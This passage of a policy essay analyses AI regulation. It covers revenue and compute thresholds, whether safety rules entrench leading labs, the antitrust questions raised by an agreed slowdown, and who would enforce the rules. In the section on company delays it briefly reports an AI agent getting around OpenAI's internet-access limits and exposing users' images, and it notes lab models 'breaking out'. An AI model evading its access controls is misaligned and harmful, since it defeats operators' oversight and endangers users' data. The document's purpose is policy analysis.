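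Fixed fines can also favour large companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.0015% for Anthropic. Anthropic's own framework avoids this by tying fines to revenue.

SB 53 places a few light duties on some smaller developers, although Amodei wrote in August that both Californian bills "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. A developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million must still publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect employees who report dangers. The law's fines apply only to large developers, but an employee punished for speaking up could sue a smaller one. A company whose models all fall below 10^26 operations has no duties under the law.

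New York's amendments to the RAISE Act helped both small and large companies. The original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amendments replaced this test with one based on revenue, which spares start-ups that have raised a lot of money but sell little. They also dropped the yearly outside audit and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. Those changes mainly help the largest developers, which the law still covers in full. The RAISE Act therefore shows more signs of companies weakening the rules that apply to them than of companies using rules to keep start-ups out.

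The venture firm a16z prefers revenue thresholds. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, an article for the firm, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argued that compute and spending are poor guides to a company's size. Developers build on one another's models, so it is hard to say how much each one spent on a model. By their estimate, the final training run for one small DeepSeek model cost less than $1,000, but all the research behind it, including Meta's, cost close to $1 billion. Computation also gets cheaper every year, so smaller and smaller companies can reach a threshold set at a fixed number of operations.

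Revenue is easier to check, but a revenue threshold can exempt the wrong companies. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas legislator's proposal that starts at $100 billion, a threshold that would have left out Anthropic in August 2026. A laboratory with billions from investors could also train a dangerous model before earning any revenue. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory through its test of research spending.

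### Whether thresholds help challengers

Amodei says rules like these slow the leaders and give smaller competitors an advantage. The hypothetical $20 million cost supports only part of this claim. An exemption spares a challenger a cost that might ruin it, but the same cost is only 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue and would barely slow the company. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 therefore favour neither the leaders nor the exempt companies by much. A rule would give challengers a real advantage only if it delayed or blocked the leaders' releases, as SB 1047 and Anthropic's framework could.

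Critics reply that a start-up escapes the cost only until it succeeds. Suppose a company keeps 20 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. Just below $500 million in revenue, it makes almost $100 million. Once revenue passes $500 million, the rule costs it $20 million, so it would have made more by staying below that threshold unless its revenue reaches $600 million.

Companies respond to such incentives. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* cites studies that found unusually many firms just below the size at which they would lose an exemption. In a conversation published by Lawfare, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier said start-ups face the same incentive under state privacy laws.

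The effect should be weaker for successful AI companies because they grow fast. A company that doubles its revenue every year goes from $500 million to $600 million in about three months, and few founders would give up that growth to save $20 million. Anthropic's test of research spending is more likely to cause trouble because it could apply to a well-funded challenger before it has many customers. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with American state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the company's proposed threshold, though the magazine thought a handful of promising ones could.

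Investors can also foresee the cost, and those who back a start-up hoping it will become a giant have to allow for the rules it would then face. At a discount rate of 10%, paying $20 million a year forever is equivalent to paying about $200 million now. If investors value a company with $500 million in revenue at $5 billion, the rule lowers that value by 4%, which is unlikely to deter many of them. A rule costing ten times as much would lower it by 40%. Investors may worry more about powers whose cost they can't estimate, such as a power to block a company's only product.

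A legislature or agency could also lower the threshold later. In a letter about a draft of SB 1047, a16z (2024) warned that a new state body could redefine which models the bill covered and would pull in more and more start-ups. The final bill addressed much of this concern. An agency could have reset the compute threshold every year with the approval of a nine-member board, but it could not have changed the $100 million floor on training cost, which would have risen only with inflation. A start-up that trained its model for $20 million would have stayed exempt whatever the agency did.

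The letter was weaker on how many companies the bill would cover. It noted that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but a company can raise that much without spending it all on compute for one model. It also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, although that threshold applied only to compute used to fine-tune (further train) a model the bill already covered.

Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes each year and the legislature decides whether to make them. But legislators wrote into the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on how California should define covered models, acknowledged the fear that agencies would extend their own powers and suggested regular reviews, set procedures and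 consistent timelines as safeguards.

Anthropic has changed the thresholds it proposes. Its *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, a fifth of the current proposal. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point, but its 2026 framework uses a tenth of that. The higher revenue cutoff exempts more small companies. The lower compute threshold is stricter, but it matters only to companies that already earn or spend a great deal, because a developer has to meet both tests before the framework applies.

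The framework also suggests that a threshold based on what a model can do may eventually make sense. The safety argument for this is good, because a dangerous model is dangerous whoever trains it. But if such a test replaced the revenue and spending tests as well, small companies would lose their exemption.

Lawmakers can also raise a threshold, which helps larger companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank asked Congress to raise that figure, and in 2018 it was raised to $250 billion. The bank had about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first but also found that the looser rules had made supervision less effective.

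Size thresholds don't help large open-weight developers, which may be unable to carry out some of a safety rule's duties. Anthropic's framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, require a developer to restrict access to a deployed model. Anthropic can do that on the computers it uses to run Claude, but a company that has published its weights can't recall them.

SB 1047 avoided part of this problem, because its shutdown duty covered only the copies a developer controlled. But it also required developers to take reasonable care that modified versions did not cause critical harm, which is difficult when anyone can modify the model. The access provision in Anthropic's framework is not limited to copies the developer controls. This is the most serious objection to Amodei's claim, since Anthropic has never published a model's weights and would not face the difficulty. A fairer rule would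 give open-weight developers a duty they could perform, such as testing before release how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards.

### What happened in other industries

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows what can happen when a rule covers small companies as well as large ones. It applies to nearly any business that handles Europeans' personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 leading websites' use of outside technology suppliers for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for visitors in the EU fell by 15%.

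Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly because Google's and Facebook's shares grew. Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Four companies with 25% each give 0.25, while one with 40% and three with 20% each give 0.28, which is 12% higher. The overall rise had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

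Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and new launches fell by half in the following quarters. Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so fewer launches probably meant fewer successes. They also estimated that the law would reduce the value consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run. That estimate depends on their economic model and leaves out any gains in privacy. The study compares the store before and after the law, so other changes in those years could explain part of the fall in apps.

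Both studies are good evidence that a broad rule can hurt small companies, but weaker evidence about AI laws whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Even so, these laws might also put small companies at a disadvantage. Websites may have kept the large suppliers because those suppliers seemed more likely to comply with the law. A hospital might likewise prefer an AI developer with a published safety framework and an outside evaluator, and an exempt start-up might have neither.

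The American meat inspection law of 1906, which critics of AI rules also cite, is a less clear case than they suggest. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted to charge packers a fee for each animal, which would have burdened large and small firms about equally. The big Chicago packers won the fight over who would pay, and the cost of $3 million a year fell on taxpayers. So the big packers gained at the expense of taxpayers more than of their smaller competitors, who also got free inspection.

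Small packers faced a fixed cost to bring their plants up to the new sanitary standards, but those that sold only within their own state escaped federal inspection until 1967. The economist Gary Libecap argued in 1992 that local slaughterhouses helped bring about the earlier inspection law of 1891 because they were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago. If he is right, part of the challenge to the leading firms came from small businesses that wanted regulation.

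American rules on debit cards show that a threshold can work as Amodei describes. In 2011 the Federal Reserve capped the fee that a large bank collects from a shop when a customer pays by debit card. Congress had exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The average fee for large banks fell from about 44 cents to 24 cents, while the fee for small banks stayed roughly the same. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia later found that payments on the exempt banks' cards had grown faster than those on large banks' cards. Start-ups such as Chime issued their cards through small banks and relied largely on the higher fees for revenue.

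The large banks had fought the cap, and they recovered some of the lost money by charging their customers more. Retailers had lobbied for the cap and gained from it, so this rule also served a business interest. The cap limited prices, whereas the AI laws deal with safety. It cut the large banks' fee on each payment by almost half, which is why the exemption was worth so much to small banks.

### Rules on uses instead of models

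Jeremy Howard, Meta and Nvidia prefer rules on how people use AI to rules on the models themselves. Rules on use can favour the leading developers, although they sound easier on small ones. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of two companies. A general developer creates an AI model and brings its safety to level b₀. A specialist, such as a maker of medical chatbots, then adapts it and can raise its safety to b₁. In the simplest version of the mathematical model, the developer pays c₀b₀² for its safety work, the specialist pays c₁(b₁ − b₀)², and they share revenue of r × b₁.

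In an invented example, c₀ and c₁ are both 1, r is 4, and the two companies share revenue equally. Each then receives 2 for every extra unit of safety. Each adds 1 unit, because beyond that point extra safety would cost it more than it receives, so the finished product reaches a safety level of 2. If a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 1.8, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 1.8 anyway.

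| Rule | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 1.1 and specialist 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe, raises the developer's profit and eliminates most of the specialist's. When the regulator sets suitable standards for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

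Laufer and colleagues present a theory without data about real companies. They assume that safer products bring in more revenue, which may not hold for dangers that customers never see. The harm in this example also comes from the rule's weakness, since a requirement above 2 on the specialist alone would make the product safer. Even so, a leading AI developer could have a selfish reason to prefer light rules on its customers, so Meta's preference for regulating uses needs the same scrutiny as Anthropic's proposals.

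### Questions to ask of a draft

Anyone can check a draft law for these effects without knowing why its supporters want it.

- **Who is covered?** The definitions are usually near the start. It helps to list the companies that meet them now and those that might in two years, including companies that adapt other people's models or publish weights.
- **What would it cost each of them?** The useful figure is a share of revenue. It should include delays and fines, and the reader should look for any duty that some of the companies couldn't perform at all.
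- **From what size does it apply?** If the full cost arrives at once, companies just above the threshold suffer most. Duties that grow with revenue avoid this.
- **Who can change the threshold?** A legislature has to do it in public. If an agency can lower the threshold on its own, start-ups should treat their exemption as temporary, and if it can raise the threshold, the public should find out who is asking it to.

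## Who gains from an agreed slowdown

Most safety rules set out what a company must do before it releases a model. A slowdown would instead limit how quickly the leading companies improve their models, and some of these companies want to agree on one with their competitors. Critics therefore accuse them of forming a cartel, a group of rivals who restrict supply so that each earns more.

### What the letter and the two essays ask for

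The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked only for tools to slow AI down later, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Both companies are challengers, although both men helped to found OpenAI.

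The signatories did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

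In his September essay, Amodei asked for a slowdown. His first step was outside evaluators, and his second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He thought the best method was a law covering every American frontier company, including unwilling ones. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said that laws take time and that he wanted companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime. Some of the talks between companies would require the government to issue what he called a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law, the American law against restricting competition.

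Altman and Musk gave the plan less support than headlines suggested. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit outside evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the whole plan.

The November essay lists legislative principles that mostly concern testing and evaluation, but it adds a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. If each new model immediately helps to build the next, progress could accelerate beyond anyone's control. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

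Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours later. They suggested capping how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the cap as confidence in safety methods grew. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), they did not explain who would enforce the cap, and they did not mention government. They offered perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, conceded that perplexity was hard to compare between companies.

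### What the companies have delayed themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed some of their own work.

| Company | When in 2026 | What it delayed or paused | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July and August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be a critical hacking risk |
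| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable model | A series of security incidents |
| Anthropic | November | Initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Work on security and alignment; Amodei said no incident had prompted it |

The details of the summer pause come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and those of the September one from 凤凰网. In one of the incidents before the September pause, an AI agent got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and exposed users' images. OpenAI said this pause hurt it competitively. The company deserves some credit for stopping, but it also had reasons besides principle, because its models keep breaking out.

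Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down, if Amodei is right that no incident forced it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. During the delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Google did not wait, and Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

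But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, so its products were new when it paused releases. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. A single day's price has many causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day waiting period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that AI might need six more generations to reach dangerous levels once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while Amodei's proposed law would add 360 to 540. Even these figures are too high, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

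Anthropic has also moved in the other direction. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, who pointed out that the company's latest safety policy dropped its commitments to slow or stop alone when it could not give enough assurance about risk. The company may have concluded that slowing alone achieves little, or may have found the promise expensive. Either way, holding it back now depends more on a law or an agreement.

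In September, Sacks said the test was whether the two leaders would slow down without asking anyone's permission. They have since done so for several weeks at a time, which counts slightly against his charge. He could reasonably answer that slowing down for a few weeks does them little harm.

### The arithmetic of a lead

As an invented example, suppose a follower is four months behind a leader when both work at full speed. If the leader drops to half speed and the follower doesn't, the follower gains half a month's worth of progress on the leader every month and catches up in eight months. If both drop to half speed, the leader keeps the same advantage in capability, but the follower now needs eight months instead of four to reach the leader's present position.

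A follower may also learn from the leader, by training on its models' outputs or copying its published methods. If half of the follower's progress comes from the leader, and that half slows as much as the leader does, then a leader that drops to half speed slows the follower to three-quarters speed.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | What happens to the four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | It disappears after 8 months |
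| Half | Three-quarters | It disappears after 16 months |
| Half | Half | It stays the same in capability and becomes 8 months of calendar time |

If the leader halved its speed, a follower that got all its progress from the leader would also drop to half speed, without any agreement. A company whose rivals mostly copy it can therefore slow down alone at little risk. Anthropic says that Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, so by its own account it has less to fear from them than from OpenAI and Google, which do most of their own research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem between those three companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down.

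A longer lead in time is worth less to the leader than it sounds, because at half speed customers comparing its product with a rival's at any given moment still see the same difference. The more obvious gain is lower costs. If a new model costs $10 billion and the leader trains three a year, working at half speed saves it $15 billion a year while it keeps selling its existing models. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (June 2026) makes this point, calling it "pretty convenient" when competitors pause and your own revenue continues.

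The follower saves money too, but it may run out of cash first. Suppose a start-up has cash for 12 months and needs eight months of work at full speed before it can sell anything. That leaves four months to spare, but at half speed the work takes 16 months and the start-up fails, unless its costs fall as well.

A slowdown also has a downside for the leader, because much of its value depends on models that don't exist yet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Two years at half speed would delay the leader's later profits by one year. At a discount rate of 10%, that cuts their present value by about 9%. A company worth $1 trillion, nearly all of it in future profits, would lose about $90 billion and save $30 billion on training. On these numbers, the leader gains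 only if the slowdown's protection against being overtaken is worth more than $60 billion to it.

### Why competition law is suspicious

Competitors who agree to limit output usually want higher prices. If two bakeries each sell 1,000 loaves a day at $2, and a loaf costs $1.50 to make, each earns $500. If they agree to bake 500 each and the price rises to $3, each earns $750, and the town gets half as much bread. Neither could do this alone, because the other would take its customers.

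The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including naked limits on output. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to pause AI development could fall into this group. In that case, a court would not consider whether the danger from AI was real.

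A court that did weigh the benefits might still reject safety as a justification. In 1978 an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic if the danger were a catastrophe that would harm people who never bought the product, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

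The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a single company's pause achieves little. A formal agreement carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test its models and trigger a pause when one failed. That is easier to defend, though one company's failure would still stop another's work. Felstead concludes that the commitments, checks and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists.

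Other lawyers see more room for joint safety work. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that several existing routes already allow it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* was more cautious and found that the statute sheltering joint research offers only partial protection. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies needed no waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He may well be right about talking, but sharing information about a cyberattack is very different from agreeing on how fast to improve a product.

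Within days of the September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Rivals publicly favouring the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, and American courts usually require more than similar behaviour to find one. But the suit shows why a cautious lawyer would want the government involved in a slowdown.

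A statute would remove most of the problem. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to stop at a certain danger level, those that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring. The statute would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. So Amodei has a good legal reason to want the government involved, whatever else he hopes to gain from it.

### The cartel charge and the reply

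Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulations would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" could not be allowed to write the rules while protected by an antitrust exemption. Gomez competes with Anthropic, so he has an interest too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request a ruse but proposed another way to structure the safety talks.

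Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would cover a coordinated slowdown. If that description is accurate and Anthropic was among those companies, the company asked for more in private than its chief executive did in public.

Critics could also quote Amodei's own essay, where he wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He sees this as removing the penalty for being careful, but a challenger would call that penalty competition. The third row of the table covers this case, in which a leader keeps its commercial advantage through a slowdown.

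The best reply is that a cartel chooses its own limits for its members' profit, while Amodei wants a public law with outside checks. But government approval has not always stopped industry agreements from serving the firms that drafted them. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 exempted American industries from antitrust law if they followed approved codes of "fair competition". Trade associations wrote many of the codes and often used them to hold prices up, until the Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935.

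A better guide is which companies the limit binds. Anthropic applies its own 14-day wait only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If Congress copied that wording, a company behind the leaders could use its new models immediately until it caught up. Suppose a generation of models takes four months and the wait adds two. The leader then moves at two-thirds of its former speed, and a follower four months behind catches up in 12 months. A cartel of leading companies would have little reason to want a rule that helps followers catch up.

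OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be safer from one another, since the limit would apply to whichever was in front. It would also apply to any challenger trying to overtake all three. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker that the officials in charge would become the plan's single point of failure. If an agency could make one company wait longer than another, it could determine which came out ahead.

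### Proposals that would cost the leaders more

People use "pacing" for different policies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what the word meant, so opponents accused its supporters of wanting things they did not want. A speed limit on everyone preserves a lead, but a fixed ceiling erodes it because the leader has to stop there, and a follower four months behind catches up in four months. Altman and Brockman's cap would work this way while it stayed fixed, but each time it rose, a leader with its next model ready would move ahead again.

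Several proposals would hurt the leading companies more than Amodei's would. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Another option would reserve 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company has to publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A third would bar companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended, which is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's wait and almost 20 times as long as Anthropic's. The proposals came out of less than a week's work, and Lifland and colleagues called them tentative.

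Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In October 2025, Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon and several leading AI scientists had similarly called for a ban on superintelligence until it was reliably safe and controllable (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*).

A ban of this kind is a fixed ceiling and would take away the product on which the leaders' valuations largely rest. They could go on selling today's models, but their rivals would soon offer equally good ones. The call for such a ban is difficult to explain if every call for caution protects Anthropic. Whether Anthropic would accept a ceiling that ended its lead would be a useful test of the company. In June, it said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei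 still rejected a pause in November, and thezvi wanted him to say plainly whether he would oppose even a pause that included everybody.

### Whether China would gain

Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argued that an international agreement would slow only the United States, because inspectors could not check what Chinese companies were training. It compared such a deal to the Paris climate agreement, under which, it said, America made immediate cuts while China let its emissions grow.

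An agreed slowdown would be very hard to verify. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate its power use, but not to determine whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Amodei accepts that checking would be hard, and wants talks with China only if limits on its access to advanced chips continue. In November he backed three bills to tighten those limits, and he praised a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other.

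The United States could slow down without Chinese agreement if its lead is large enough. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If American companies dropped to half speed, a six-month lead would last 12 months against a rival that made all its own progress. It would last 24 months against a rival that got half its progress from American models, because that half would slow too. Lifland and colleagues rely on this slowing of Chinese progress, arguing that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Nobody knows what share of Chinese progress comes from those sources. If the lead is only three months, it would last half as long in either case, and the case for slowing down without China is much weaker.

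Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. That reading is understandable, since the proposal comes with chip controls. If the Chinese government shared this view, it would have little reason to slow down.

Stopping distillation, as Amodei wants, would also weaken the answer. It would slow Chinese companies at first, but it would also make them less dependent on American models, so an American slowdown would hold them back less.

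## Who would enforce the rules and who pays them

A speed limit on AI development or a testing rule restrains the leading companies only as far as its enforcers make them comply. If those companies could choose the enforcers, pay them or censor their reports, even a strict law might end up protecting the companies.

### Four tests of independence

Readers can judge any proposed enforcer partly by who pays it, who appoints it, who may publish its findings, and who may block a model or black out part of a report.

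Even when a rule is clear, inspections can be distorted if the company being inspected chooses and pays the inspector. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. For about half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is unclear how much each one helped. AI is also harder to audit than pollution, because no instrument measures whether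 a model is safe.

People in the AI dispute have proposed several kinds of enforcer. In June Amodei called for an agency that could block models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Hassabis suggested a body like FINRA, the brokers' regulator, while Sacks would rely on courts. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, already work inside Anthropic and, with narrower access, OpenAI.

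| Enforcer | Who pays | Who appoints | Who may publish | Who may block or redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency, as for aircraft or drugs | Taxpayers, often with fees from industry | The government | The agency, except for trade secrets | The agency may block a product |
| Industry body like FINRA (Hassabis) | Member companies | Members fill part of the board | The body | The body may punish members, under federal supervision |
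| Licensed private bodies (Ball) | Probably the developers | The government licenses them and each developer picks one | Depends on the licence | A body may refuse a certificate, but developers can operate without one |
| Embedded evaluators (METR at Anthropic) | Donors | The company | The evaluators | The company may redact; the evaluators can't block |
| Liability in court | Taxpayers pay the judges | The state; injured people bring the cases | The court, though many settlements are secret | Judges rarely block a product before it does harm |

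### Government approval and the "DMV for AI"

An agency does well on these tests, but it can hand its work back to the industry. The FAA let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would face the same temptation, since few people outside the leading companies can test a frontier model. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework would let an agency block models but have each developer hire its own independent evaluator. That arrangement resembles the one in Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors.

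Sacks objects instead that a "DMV for AI" would keep models waiting for approval while China raced ahead. The wait would depend on the agency's spare capacity. Suppose the agency can test ten models a month on average, and both submissions and testing times vary at random. If developers submit an average of five a month, the average model spends 1/(10 − 5) of a month at the agency, or about six days. If they submit nine, it spends a month there, and if they submit 9.5, it spends two months.

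A law that covered only a few developers might produce a short queue, unless it required approval for every change. Ball points out that companies update their models almost weekly, so he would regulate a company's safety practices as a whole rather than each model separately. This would also avoid most of the queue.

Kahn answered Sacks by pointing to other regulated trades. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, though California's law has since made this less true. Kahn added that most people accept driving licences and vehicle inspections, and that regulation is not the main reason a few carmakers dominate their industry. He also noted that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating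 nuclear material.

His examples show that industries can thrive under safety rules, but they don't show that prior approval is quick. A restaurant, for example, needs no permission to serve a new dish. Drug approval is a closer comparison, and its history supports both men. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically took more than two years to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in exchange for deadlines, and by the end of the decade a typical review took about a year.

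Shortening the queue made the FDA more dependent on the companies it regulates, whose fees now supply nearly half of its budget. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues also reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

### Industry bodies and competing certifiers

FINRA's members fund it and help run it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Hassabis's proposed body would need a similarly strong supervisor, and no American agency yet has such authority over frontier AI. The body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which can risk offending any one of its roughly 3,000 firms. If it drew most of its money from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, it would struggle if one of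 them left.

Under Ball's plan, certifiers would compete on cost and technical standards. He expects this competition to reveal which methods work, and he includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, changed its legal status so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would oversee it. That office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

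Under this plan, certification also limits lawsuits, so a lenient certifier would do more harm. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital might be unable to recover its losses from the developer. Developers would still be subject to consumer protection and civil rights law.

### Liability without prior approval

Courts do well on who appoints the enforcer, because a company can't choose its judge and anyone it has injured can sue. They can also enforce rules without a new agency. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

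Liability is a good addition to checks before release, but a weak substitute for them when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the danger. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to what insurers could pay. A lawsuit also can't undo a catastrophe, and it may be difficult to prove which model caused an attack.

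### METR's ties to Anthropic

Critics of Amodei's choice of METR objected that the nonprofit belonged to Anthropic's own circle. The blogger Gyges made this objection most fully in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), and flatly concluded that it is not.

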